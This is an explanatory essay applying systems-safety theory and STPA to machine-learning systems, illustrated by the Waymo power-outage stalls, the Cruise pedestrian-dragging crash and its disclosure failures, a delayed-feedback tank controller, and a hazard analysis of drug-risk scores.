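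Downer also shows that a single component can cause an accident nobody foresaw, without any complex interaction. In 1988 a large section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Engineers had good reason to believe that inspectors would find any crack long before it became dangerous, but they had not realised that many tiny cracks in the metal along a row of rivets could suddenly join up.

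### Where machine learning fits

Matthijs Maas (2018), Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), and Bianchi and colleagues (2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI. Many ML systems show the signs of interactive complexity that Perrow described. Developers only partly understand how a large model reaches its output. Users often see a score or an answer without the evidence behind it, so their information is indirect. Many organisations may also rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes, which connects them in ways they may not know about.

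Coupling depends mostly on what surrounds the model. The nurse on the invented ward can visit a patient without waiting for a new score, so the ward has some slack. If the hospital connected the same model to a pump that changed a drug dose automatically, a wrong score could harm a patient before anyone saw it. Slack also shrinks when AI agents act on one another's outputs with no person in between.

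ML as a whole therefore has no one place on Perrow's chart. Leveson and colleagues make the same objection to placing whole industries on it, since designers choose how tightly to couple each system. It is more useful to ask how much time passes between a particular system's wrong output and a loss, and who could notice and intervene in that time.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced this check early on as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller outages.

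In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo says that a car may send a request to remote staff even when it could confidently proceed, and calls this "a helpful safety redundancy". The staff work as a shared pool and normally reply within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Cars settle most requests themselves before anyone answers, but a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits for a reply.

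In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

1. From about noon some signals were dark, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
2. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars, because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections.
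4. At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up the removal of its cars.

A queue can grow quickly even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose a remote team can answer 30 requests a minute from a fleet of cars and usually receives 20. If a power cut raises the number to 36, the queue grows by six cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait four minutes for a reply. A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. Ignoring this shared cause is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that share a power supply.

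The delays then spread. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suggests that this is difficult for a company that handles each car as if it were independent. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

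Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported the second figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although one car could stop several times. Waymo also says that not all the stops involved dark signals, that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These figures do not measure the harm to other people. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

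Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Whether any component failed depends on what Waymo required of its remote staff. If they had to answer every request within seconds, they did not meet their specification. Waymo has not published such a requirement, and it keeps the ratio of staff to cars confidential. Testing the remote team alone could have revealed the team's limit, but only if the testers had known how many cars might request help at once.

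The case fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's. It did not require several failures inside Waymo's system, and the company had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. It was also foreseeable, since Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. Perrow's warning about safeguards does apply, because the stationary cars were waiting for a safety check.

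Waymo's remedy was to remove the interaction, much as Babcock & Wilcox had done. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product manager told ABC7 News, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. However, cars now lose the check by remote staff during a blackout, when traffic is least orderly. If that check was preventing crashes at dark intersections, Waymo has replaced one hazard with another. Finding out would require a record of how often staff told cars to wait.

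On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, in the gridlock after a fireworks display. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of charge. As in December, the stationary cars could have blocked an ambulance, but a remedy for dark traffic signals would not have kept the cars from running out of charge.

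## How a controller comes to act on a wrong picture

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the pumps because their instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water. Premise 3 generalizes from such cases to the claim that losses in complex systems come about mainly when a controller acts on a wrong picture of the process. Leveson makes a similar claim in the 2004 paper, writing that accidents, particularly those that arise from interactions between parts, "most often" result from such a mismatch. In one of the paper's examples, software raised an aircraft's landing gear while the aircraft was on the ground. In another, a computer that had not registered a landing overrode the pilots' attempts to brake. But Leveson gives no count of accidents, so "most often" is an expert's impression.

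### The control loop

In a control loop, the controller's actions change the process, feedback about the change updates the process model, and the controller uses the updated model to choose its next action. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) uses the term "control algorithm" for the rule the controller follows to choose an action. On the invented ward, that rule is to visit patients above 60 first.

In Thomas's account, a process model covers the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that should hold between its variables. A controller can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The nurse knew that an infection can become dangerous within hours, but was wrong about the current state of bed 14.

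Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller must

1. have a goal, such as preventing patients from declining unnoticed,
2. be able to act on the process,
3. be able to observe its state, and
4. have a model of it.

The nurse had a goal and could visit any bed. When the laboratory was slow, the third condition failed because the display showed no new information about the patient. The nurse's model then became wrong, and nothing revealed the error.

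Dobbe applies the same conditions to AI and adds that people who work with an AI system need a model of its behavior as well as a model of the process. The nurse needed to know that the display keeps showing an old score until a new blood result arrives. Leveson also rejects the common argument that software is not safety-critical if it only gives advice. The ward's model never orders a visit, but the nurse's decisions depend on it.

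### How feedback goes wrong

Feedback can be absent. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a pilot entered "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The cockpit displays left out any beacon the aircraft had already passed, so the crew did not realise the one they were looking for was behind them.

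Feedback can also be late, like the score on the ward or the temperature printout at Three Mile Island, or false, like the light there that showed a valve as closed when it was open. Feedback can be false even when the sensor works as designed. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors were within their design limits when they falsely signalled touchdown.

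A controller sometimes misreads accurate feedback. Ariane's main computer, for example, treated genuine diagnostic data as flight data. People also misread accurate signals, especially when they have too many to follow.

Finally, a controller may understand the feedback but not act on it. Before the Challenger launch, NASA had data on damage to the seals from earlier flights, and engineers had warned about the cold. A manager who fully understood such a warning and launched anyway would have made a bad decision with a correct picture, which would be a failure of control but would not support premise 3. The actual managers were counting on the second seal, so their picture was wrong in at least that respect.

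These types overlap. Thomas attributes the lander's error to the feedback, because a touchdown signal arrived while the lander was in the air. Leveson says the software misinterpreted noise from a sensor. Both descriptions fit the facts, but an engineer will look for a better sensor after accepting the first and better software after accepting the second.

Some accidents involve no obvious error about the state of the process. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, it should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst and started to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported, correctly as far as anyone knows, that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate,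 so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

No component failed, and the computer had accurate information about the gearbox. The control algorithm was at fault, because leaving everything unchanged is safe only if no change is already under way. The programmers arguably had a wrong picture of the reactor when they wrote the rule, and Leveson's scheme allows for this because it counts models that were wrong from the start, including those due to mistaken software requirements. But counting more kinds of error as wrong pictures makes it easier to say that wrong pictures cause most accidents.

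*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) also lists causes elsewhere in the control loop, such as broken components and unidentified disturbances. Analysts would have to sort a sample of accidents into these categories to test premise 3.

### Two controllers, one process

When two controllers share a process, each needs a picture of what the other is doing. On an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and wrongly assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. The aircraft would have controlled its airspeed automatically if both had been off. Because one was still on, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different descent mode, which contributed to its crash short of the runway.

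Controllers can also leave a gap in coverage when they have different beliefs about who is responsible for what. In 1994 two American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. An officer on surveillance duty believed she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The air traffic controller for the area north of that line believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

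Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where different groups worked on the same thing, though these areas made up only a small percentage of the total. Coordination problems are a plausible reason, but shared areas may also contain more dangerous work, and the percentage alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

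### An accurate reading, one minute old

A controller's wrong picture of its system can do harm even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a controller tries to keep the water in a tank at a marked level. Once a minute it reads the error, which is the water's height above the mark in centimetres, and corrects the level by 1.5 times that amount. The water starts 10 centimetres too high.

A controller corrects the water level once a minute, by 1.5 times the error it reads, and the water starts 10 centimetres too high. If its readings are current, the controller removes 15 centimetres, which leaves the water 5 centimetres too low. It then adds 7.5 centimetres, which leaves the water 2.5 centimetres too high, and the error soon dies out. If each reading takes a minute to arrive and the controller treats it as current, the first correction is the same, provided the water had been steady. A minute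 later the controller still reads 10 centimetres too high and removes another 15, which leaves the water 20 centimetres too low.

| Minute | Error with fresh readings (cm) | Error with readings one minute old (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | 36.25 |

The swings keep growing until the tank overflows or runs dry. Yet every reading was accurate when the sensor took it, the valves move exactly the amount of water the controller orders, and the controller follows its formula.

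In general, let *x*(*t*) be the error at minute *t*, and let *k* be the multiple of the reading that the controller corrects. With fresh readings,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*).

The error shrinks if 1 − *k* lies between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2. With readings one minute old,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − 1).

The limit on *k* comes from solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same number *r* every minute. This requires *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0, and the two values of *r* that satisfy the equation multiply to *k*. If *k* is above 0.25, they are a pair of complex numbers, each of size √*k*, and the error swings back and forth. The swings die out only if *k* is below 1. If *k* is between 0 and 0.25, both values are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without swinging. So *k* must be between 0 and 1, which is half the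 range that is safe with fresh readings. At *k* = 1.5 the swings grow by about 22 per cent a minute.

With fresh readings, the best value is *k* = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. With readings one minute old, the same value makes the level swing forever between 10 centimetres too high and 10 centimetres too low. An engineer who tuned the controller in isolation would choose *k* = 1, and the level in the real tank would never settle.

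The delay causes the problem because the controller's model leaves it out. If the model included the one-minute delay, the controller could subtract the correction it had made since the reading was taken. After the first minute, it would subtract the 15 centimetres it had already removed from the old reading of 10 and get the true error of −5. As long as nothing else disturbed the water, *k* = 1.5 would work again. More generally, Leveson argues that a controller with delayed feedback needs a model that predicts when its actions have taken effect.

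### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), filed two reports on the event with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, on the company's dealings with officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, a technical analysis that Cruise released with parts blacked out. Koopman (2024) combines the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both present events as favourably to Cruise as possible. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also the law firm's client and that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

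The pedestrian had crossed in front of the Cruise car against a "Do Not Walk" signal and then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she crossed its lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. That prediction was correct, but a human driver in a Nissan then hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's lane. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path.

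| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian. | Neither the Nissan nor the pedestrian was due to enter the car's path. |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. | It was tracking her only intermittently and did not brake. |
| −0.25 | She was directly in front of the car. | Something occupied the space ahead, and the software began to brake and steer. |
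| 0 | The front bumper hit her at about 30 km/h. | The car had a collision on its side. |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath. | The car was not in an acceptable place to stop. |
| 1.83 | The car moved off and dragged her. | It was carrying out a pullover. |
| 5.8 | The car was still dragging her. | One wheel's rotation did not match the others, so the car had to stop. |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 6 metres from its first stop. | |

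The software misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision because it worked out the location from the objects it had been tracking just before impact. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg pointing towards the next lane. After a frontal collision, the software would have made an emergency stop and kept the car there. It was designed to treat a side collision as less severe and pull over in the outermost lane.

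The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place. If the wheel mismatch had not interrupted the pullover, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. She survived with severe injuries.

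Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for cars that stalled in traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car should have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

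Waymo's cars blocked streets during the power cut because they were waiting for the same sort of confirmation. Waiting still makes sense after a collision with a pedestrian, because moving too soon can kill someone. Such collisions seldom happen to dozens of cars at once, so waiting after each one would be unlikely to overwhelm the remote staff.

### What the company and its regulators knew

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona. According to notes of later interviews, one saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. But Cruise at first classified the event as a minor collision, based on the remote team's description. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

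Better evidence reached the company slowly. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the pictures were not in Cruise's database until 2.23 am. At 3.45 an engineer who had looked at data from the remote centre told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. The full video was ready at 2.14, but Cruise's system alerted staff to it only at 6.28, after processing all the other data from the car.

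Meanwhile, managers were correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Just after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, which the team believed at the time. By the morning, senior members of the team knew about the dragging, but staff kept giving reporters the same line well into the afternoon. Missing feedback caused the original error, but the line was repeated because people who had the right information decided not to use it.

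The company had a correct picture when it made another decision that day. Engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed its main regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In the meeting with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the video kept freezing. Two participants recalled that the presenter paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though NHTSA received the full video that afternoon.

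California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present recalled playing the whole video. Quinn Emanuel thinks they probably did, or tried to, but that a poor connection may have hidden the end. City officials saw the video clearly later that day, noticed the dragging and asked about it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it.

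The DMV's officials expected Cruise to tell them what mattered, and Cruise expected officials to ask about whatever concerned them. When NHTSA was preparing to open an investigation, Cruise complained in its notes for a call with the agency that NHTSA's officials had not expressed any remaining concerns, but those officials could not have asked at the meeting about something they had not seen.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead its regulators, and blamed poor leadership and coordination. It also reported that some employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. If they saw that the DMV had a wrong picture and didn't correct it, honest misreading does not explain their conduct.

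### Whose mistake is a misreading?

A defender of component analysis can object that reading feedback is the function of some component. On this view, a wrong reading is a failure of that component, and the control loop adds nothing to the explanation.

The objection does not work for the water tank. The sensor's readings are true, and the controller responds to them as its designer intended. An engineer could stop the swings by speeding up the sensor, setting *k* below 1, making the controller allow for its last correction, or having it act only every second minute. Neither part is broken, because the controller's setting is fine with a faster sensor and the sensor is fine with a gentler controller. The fault is in the combination of *k* and the delay, so an engineer needs to know both to find it.

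The objection is much stronger for the movement of the Cruise car. One subsystem had to determine where the collision had occurred, and Exponent names its wrong answer as the root cause of the movement. When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars, it said that the defect was in the collision detection subsystem and that an update would have kept the car stationary. Repairing one part would have prevented the dragging, so by the standard set out earlier, this case counts against the strong reading, under which hazards come from interaction rather than component failure.

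Exponent also reports that it found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. This seems to mean only that the programs ran as written, so it supports the system view less than it appears to. Koopman calls a shortcoming in the design itself a functional insufficiency, as distinct from a defect in how engineers carried out the design. Since Cruise has not published the subsystem's full specification, outsiders cannot say whether the subsystem met it. The map is a clearer case, because labeling the edge of a lane wrongly would violate any reasonable specification. The claim that every part worked is therefore hard to sustain.

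The system view does explain why one wrong output was enough to set the car moving. Cruise's design let the car move after a collision without first locating the person. A rule requiring the car to wait for remote staff would probably have prevented the dragging, even with the faulty detector and map. It would also protect people from undiscovered detection errors, whereas the software update addresses a known one.

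A misreading in Cruise's paperwork is closer to the water tank example. Cruise had to update its report to NHTSA ten days after the crash, and a paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no," and said he had not heard back from the police. He meant only that he had no news of her condition. His reply was true, but the paralegal naturally read it as an answer to both questions, checked a database that showed no updates, and reported that nothing had changed. Cruise did not require a lawyer to review a report that contained no changes, and the report again left out the dragging.

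## Analysing a system's behaviour: a drug-risk score step by step

Investigators pieced together the Cruise crash afterwards, from logs and interviews. *Behaviour analysis* looks for such paths to harm in advance, by studying what a whole system does over time in its setting, as opposed to how well one part scores on a test. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, does this in four steps:

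1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, a map of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. List the *unsafe control actions*. These lead to a hazard because a controller takes them, omits them, mistimes them or continues them for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

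Analysts usually repeat the steps, because a later one often reveals a hazard missing from the first.

The 2022 study of prescription drugs applies the method to an ML model. All 50 US states and the District of Columbia have prescription drug monitoring programmes, which record who has received opioids and other controlled drugs. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of the 51 programmes used an ML risk score, and that five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to use one. Many rely on the same product, NarxCare, from Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a doctor who looks up a patient sees a few three-digit scores above charts of past prescriptions.

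The team consisted of five ML researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they analysed an imagined score modelled on the real ones, using manuals, laws, pharmacy procedures and published research.

### Step one: losses and hazards

The team began with about 30 losses and combined them into five groups:

1. Death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
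2. Unequal benefits or harms for different groups
3. Social or economic injury, such as a lost job or a breach of privacy
4. Worse healthcare, for example because a doctor drops a patient
5. Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, as when a patient who cannot get a prescription buys drugs illegally

They then listed 10 hazards and linked each one to the losses it could cause. The hazards include over-prescribing, under-prescribing, a leaked score, a wrongly high or low score, and *abandonment*, which means that a doctor stops treating a patient. Abandonment can lead to four of the five groups of losses. (The 2023 paper counts 11 hazards, apparently because wrongly high and wrongly low scores have separate rows in the table.)

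One of the 10 hazards is "problematic/biased data", which breaks the handbook's rule that a hazard must not name a component. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from causes in particular components easily overlook less obvious causes.

An analyst inverts each hazard to get a requirement, called a safety constraint. For abandonment, the constraint might be that patients keep access to a prescriber for as long as they need treatment. A second constraint applies if the hazard occurs anyway. If a doctor drops a patient, somebody must notice and arrange other care.

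Step one also asks what the system is for. Calls for risk scores mostly cited overdose deaths and addiction, but Jatho and colleagues concluded that the model's training objective was to reduce *drug diversion*, the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Reducing diversion might prevent some deaths but cause others if patients who are refused treatment turn to more dangerous drugs. Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. The team says only that these figures do not rule out this harm. The figures are little evidence that it occurred, because illegally made fentanyl could have increased deaths regardless of what doctors prescribed.

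It is also uncertain whether the real product has this mismatch. The article in the AI Incident Database reports that Appriss also offered states a separate Overdose Risk Score, that at least eight had signed up, and that only the company knew exactly how it was derived. The finding was also not a fair test of whether STPA can identify hazards in advance. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that others had already identified the mismatch through substantial research, and the team had read research on these scores before and during the analysis.

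### Unfairness as a hazard

Engineers can treat unfairness as a hazard if they can describe it as a state of the system, such as "equally ill patients receive different care depending on their race". Inverting that sentence gives a constraint, but it is hard to apply. Aviation regulators have fixed the minimum distance between aircraft, so anyone can check whether two aircraft are too close. Unequal care has no agreed measure or limit, so analysts have to choose both. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, whereas people dispute which harms of AI are acceptable.

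The line between hazard and loss is also harder to draw. When two aircraft come too close, nobody has been hurt yet, and the crews may still avoid a collision. But if one group of patients has received worse care, the loss has already happened. To leave time for prevention, analysts have to place the hazard earlier, for example when scores understate one group's illness but nobody has yet used them to allocate care.

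Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a score of this kind. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Patients with the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in roughly the top half. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

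The model predicted each patient's healthcare costs for the coming year, and its inputs did not include race. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients' actual costs that year averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

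Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and unequal treatment. An accurate forecast of costs therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

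This supports the view that fairness is a property of the system. The model predicted costs as its makers intended, and a tester who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have passed it. If the hospital had used the forecast only to plan its budget, it would not have denied anyone care. The unfairness arose because the hospital used a forecast of costs to decide who needed help, in a country where equally ill people do not receive equal care. The doctors corrected little of it. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

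The remedy, however, changed only one component, the *label*, which is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced cost alone with a combination of cost and health. In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

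Repairing one part removed most of the bias in the scores, which counts against the strong reading of the system view, that hazards come from interaction rather than component failure. The result fits the weak reading, because a test of the model alone would have exposed the problem only if the tester had known to compare the scores with illness, and the need for that comparison depends on what the hospital used the scores for. Jatho and colleagues suggest that STPA could have revealed this need early in development. This is plausible, since analysts consider the system's goal in step one, but Jatho and colleagues already knew about the problem when they wrote.

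### Who decides what counts as a loss

Whether a model has the wrong target depends on whose goals the analyst writes down. The manufacturer of the health-cost score could have argued that there was no mismatch. Obermeyer and colleagues call its choice of label reasonable, because the programme existed partly to reduce costs.

The drug-risk study has the same difficulty, because its finding about the mismatch partly depends on the researchers' choice of stakeholders. Jatho and colleagues put patients first, followed by doctors and pharmacists, and their five groups of losses do not include diversion itself. That choice is defensible, but a drug enforcement agency would probably have listed diversion as a loss, and the score's target would then have matched one of the system's goals.

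Leveson and Thomas leave the list of losses to the stakeholders, and add that management, regulators or customers may define it. A patient whose state buys a risk score belongs to none of these three groups. One answer is to consult more widely. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help them analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Some were useful surprises, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But they designed controls for only three of the 50, so the longer list mostly postponed the choice of what to protect.

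Someone must also decide which interests do not count. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the disregard or violation of something a stakeholder values. Taken literally, this would include the lost income of a dealer who resells prescription pills. The handbook allows stakeholders to rank their losses but gives no method for settling disagreements about the ranking. This matters for drug-risk scores because a rule that prevents over-prescribing can easily cause under-prescribing, and both are on the list of hazards.

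STPA has least to offer when harm is the purpose of a policy. Leveson and Thomas define hazards as states that the system should never enter, which excludes states it must be in to do its job. For example, "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, although flying can lead to a crash. If a government wanted to drive certain patients out of treatment, their loss of treatment would be part of the system's normal operation, so the government's own analysts would not list it as a hazard. Outsiders could list it and use the control structure to identify which office gave the orders. But they would disagree with the government about its goal, and better control would only make the policy more effective.

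The harm from many real policies is neither wholly accidental nor wholly intended. Officials who send warning letters to doctors want them to prescribe fewer opioids, and can foresee that some people in pain will get less relief. A system's owner may also have unstated uses for it. Jatho and colleagues ask whether a patient's drug-risk score could end up in background checks or in software for hiring and credit decisions. They recommend analysing such uses separately, whether or not the uses are legal.

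### Step two: who controls what

In a control structure, controllers stand above the things they control. Arrows for control actions point down, and arrows for feedback point up. An arrow does not imply obedience, since a doctor may ignore a score. The team identified seven main control loops and analysed two: patient care, and the developers' decisions about data. Their notes on patients, doctors and pharmacists describe roughly the following arrangement:

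| Who is subject to control | How the scoring system influences them | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | An overall risk score and separate scores for three types of drug | Prescriptions, diagnoses, choice of doctors and pharmacies, payment behaviour, arrest history, prescriptions for pets |
| Doctors | Their patients' average score and the average opioid dose they prescribe, with warning letters above certain limits | Prescriptions, patients retained, doses compared with a standard that ignores the patient's health |
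| Pharmacists | A requirement to consider the score before filling a prescription | Prescriptions filled, procedures completed |

The notes on pharmacists also contain an unanswered question about how anyone audits their part in the system. Analysts often find such gaps because they have to label every arrow.

The score may not control patients at all. It reaches them through a doctor or pharmacist, so one could equally call it feedback to the doctor. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing a command with feedback seldom affects the result, because analysts look for faults in both at step four.

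The map does show that a doctor receives two messages about a patient with a high score, one about the patient's risk and one about the doctor's own record. The doctor's record is involved because the patient raises the averages the programme uses to judge the doctor, and some states require the programme by law to report unusual prescribing to the police.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

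The team then went through the ways in which a risk score could be unsafe:

| Control action | Hazards it can lead to |
|---|---|
| No score, so the system shows zero | Over-prescribing, if the patient is prone to addiction |
| A score | Abandonment, less effective treatment, a patient who gives up on medical care |
| A score that comes too early or too late | Marked "not applicable" |
| A score that is too low | Over-prescribing, wrong scores, too many missed cases |
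| A score that is too high | Under-prescribing, wrongly high scores, abandonment, less effective treatment, a patient who gives up on medical care, too many false alarms |

The table contains four unsafe control actions. The loop for data decisions contributed nine more, which brings the total to 13.

The first row describes a problem much like the one on the invented hospital ward. A doctor who sees a zero cannot tell whether the patient is at low risk or the system has no score, and testing the model on complete records would not reveal it.

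Dismissing timing in the third row looks like a mistake. On the ward, a patient lost two healthy kidneys because a score came late. A drug-risk score can also be out of date, for instance if a pharmacy takes several days to report a prescription. STPA makes analysts consider timing but cannot stop them from dismissing it too quickly, though the table lets a reviewer see that they did.

Most of the entries are also too brief to act on. Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe control action to name the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is needed because engineers would never have included an action that was always unsafe. One part of the last row, written out in full, might read: "The scoring program gives a high score to a patient who is taking opioids as prescribed, which can lead to abandonment."

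### Step four: from a high score to a requirement

Analysts now ask how this could happen and how it could end in a loss. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers tend to get stuck on it. Jatho and colleagues describe the path from a score to abandonment in general terms. In an invented case, it might run as follows:

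1. A woman with a rare and painful disease sees four specialists and uses two pharmacies, because one often runs out of her medicine.
2. The scoring program treats several doctors and pharmacies as signs of risk. Its data do not include the referrals that explain her visits, so it gives her a score of 650.
3. Her doctor sees the number but not the reasons for it. The doctor also knows that patients with high scores attract official attention.
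4. The doctor stops treating her. Other doctors look up the same score and decline to take her on.
5. She buys pills from a dealer and takes a fatal overdose.

The doctor's incentive is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the doctor has 20 patients on opioids, of whom 18 score 200 and two score 650. The average is

(18 × 200 + 2 × 650) / 20 = 245.

If the doctor drops the two patients with high scores, the average falls to 200. Nobody's risk has fallen, and two people have lost their treatment, but the practice looks safer to an official who watches only the average. The official is a controller with a wrong picture of the process, even though every figure is correct.

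The scenario suggests at least two requirements. Doctors must not end treatment because of a score until someone has checked what raised it, and officials must not judge doctors by a figure that improves when they drop a patient. Each requirement can be met in more than one way. For the second, officials could keep counting a patient for a year after the doctor drops them, or leave out patients whose treatment another doctor has approved. The analysts would then examine the new control in the same way, since a slow approval, for example, could leave a patient without medicine.

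Each requirement stays linked to its scenario, unsafe control action, hazard and losses. If a hospital's managers later want to remove the check to save time, they can look up which deaths it was meant to prevent.

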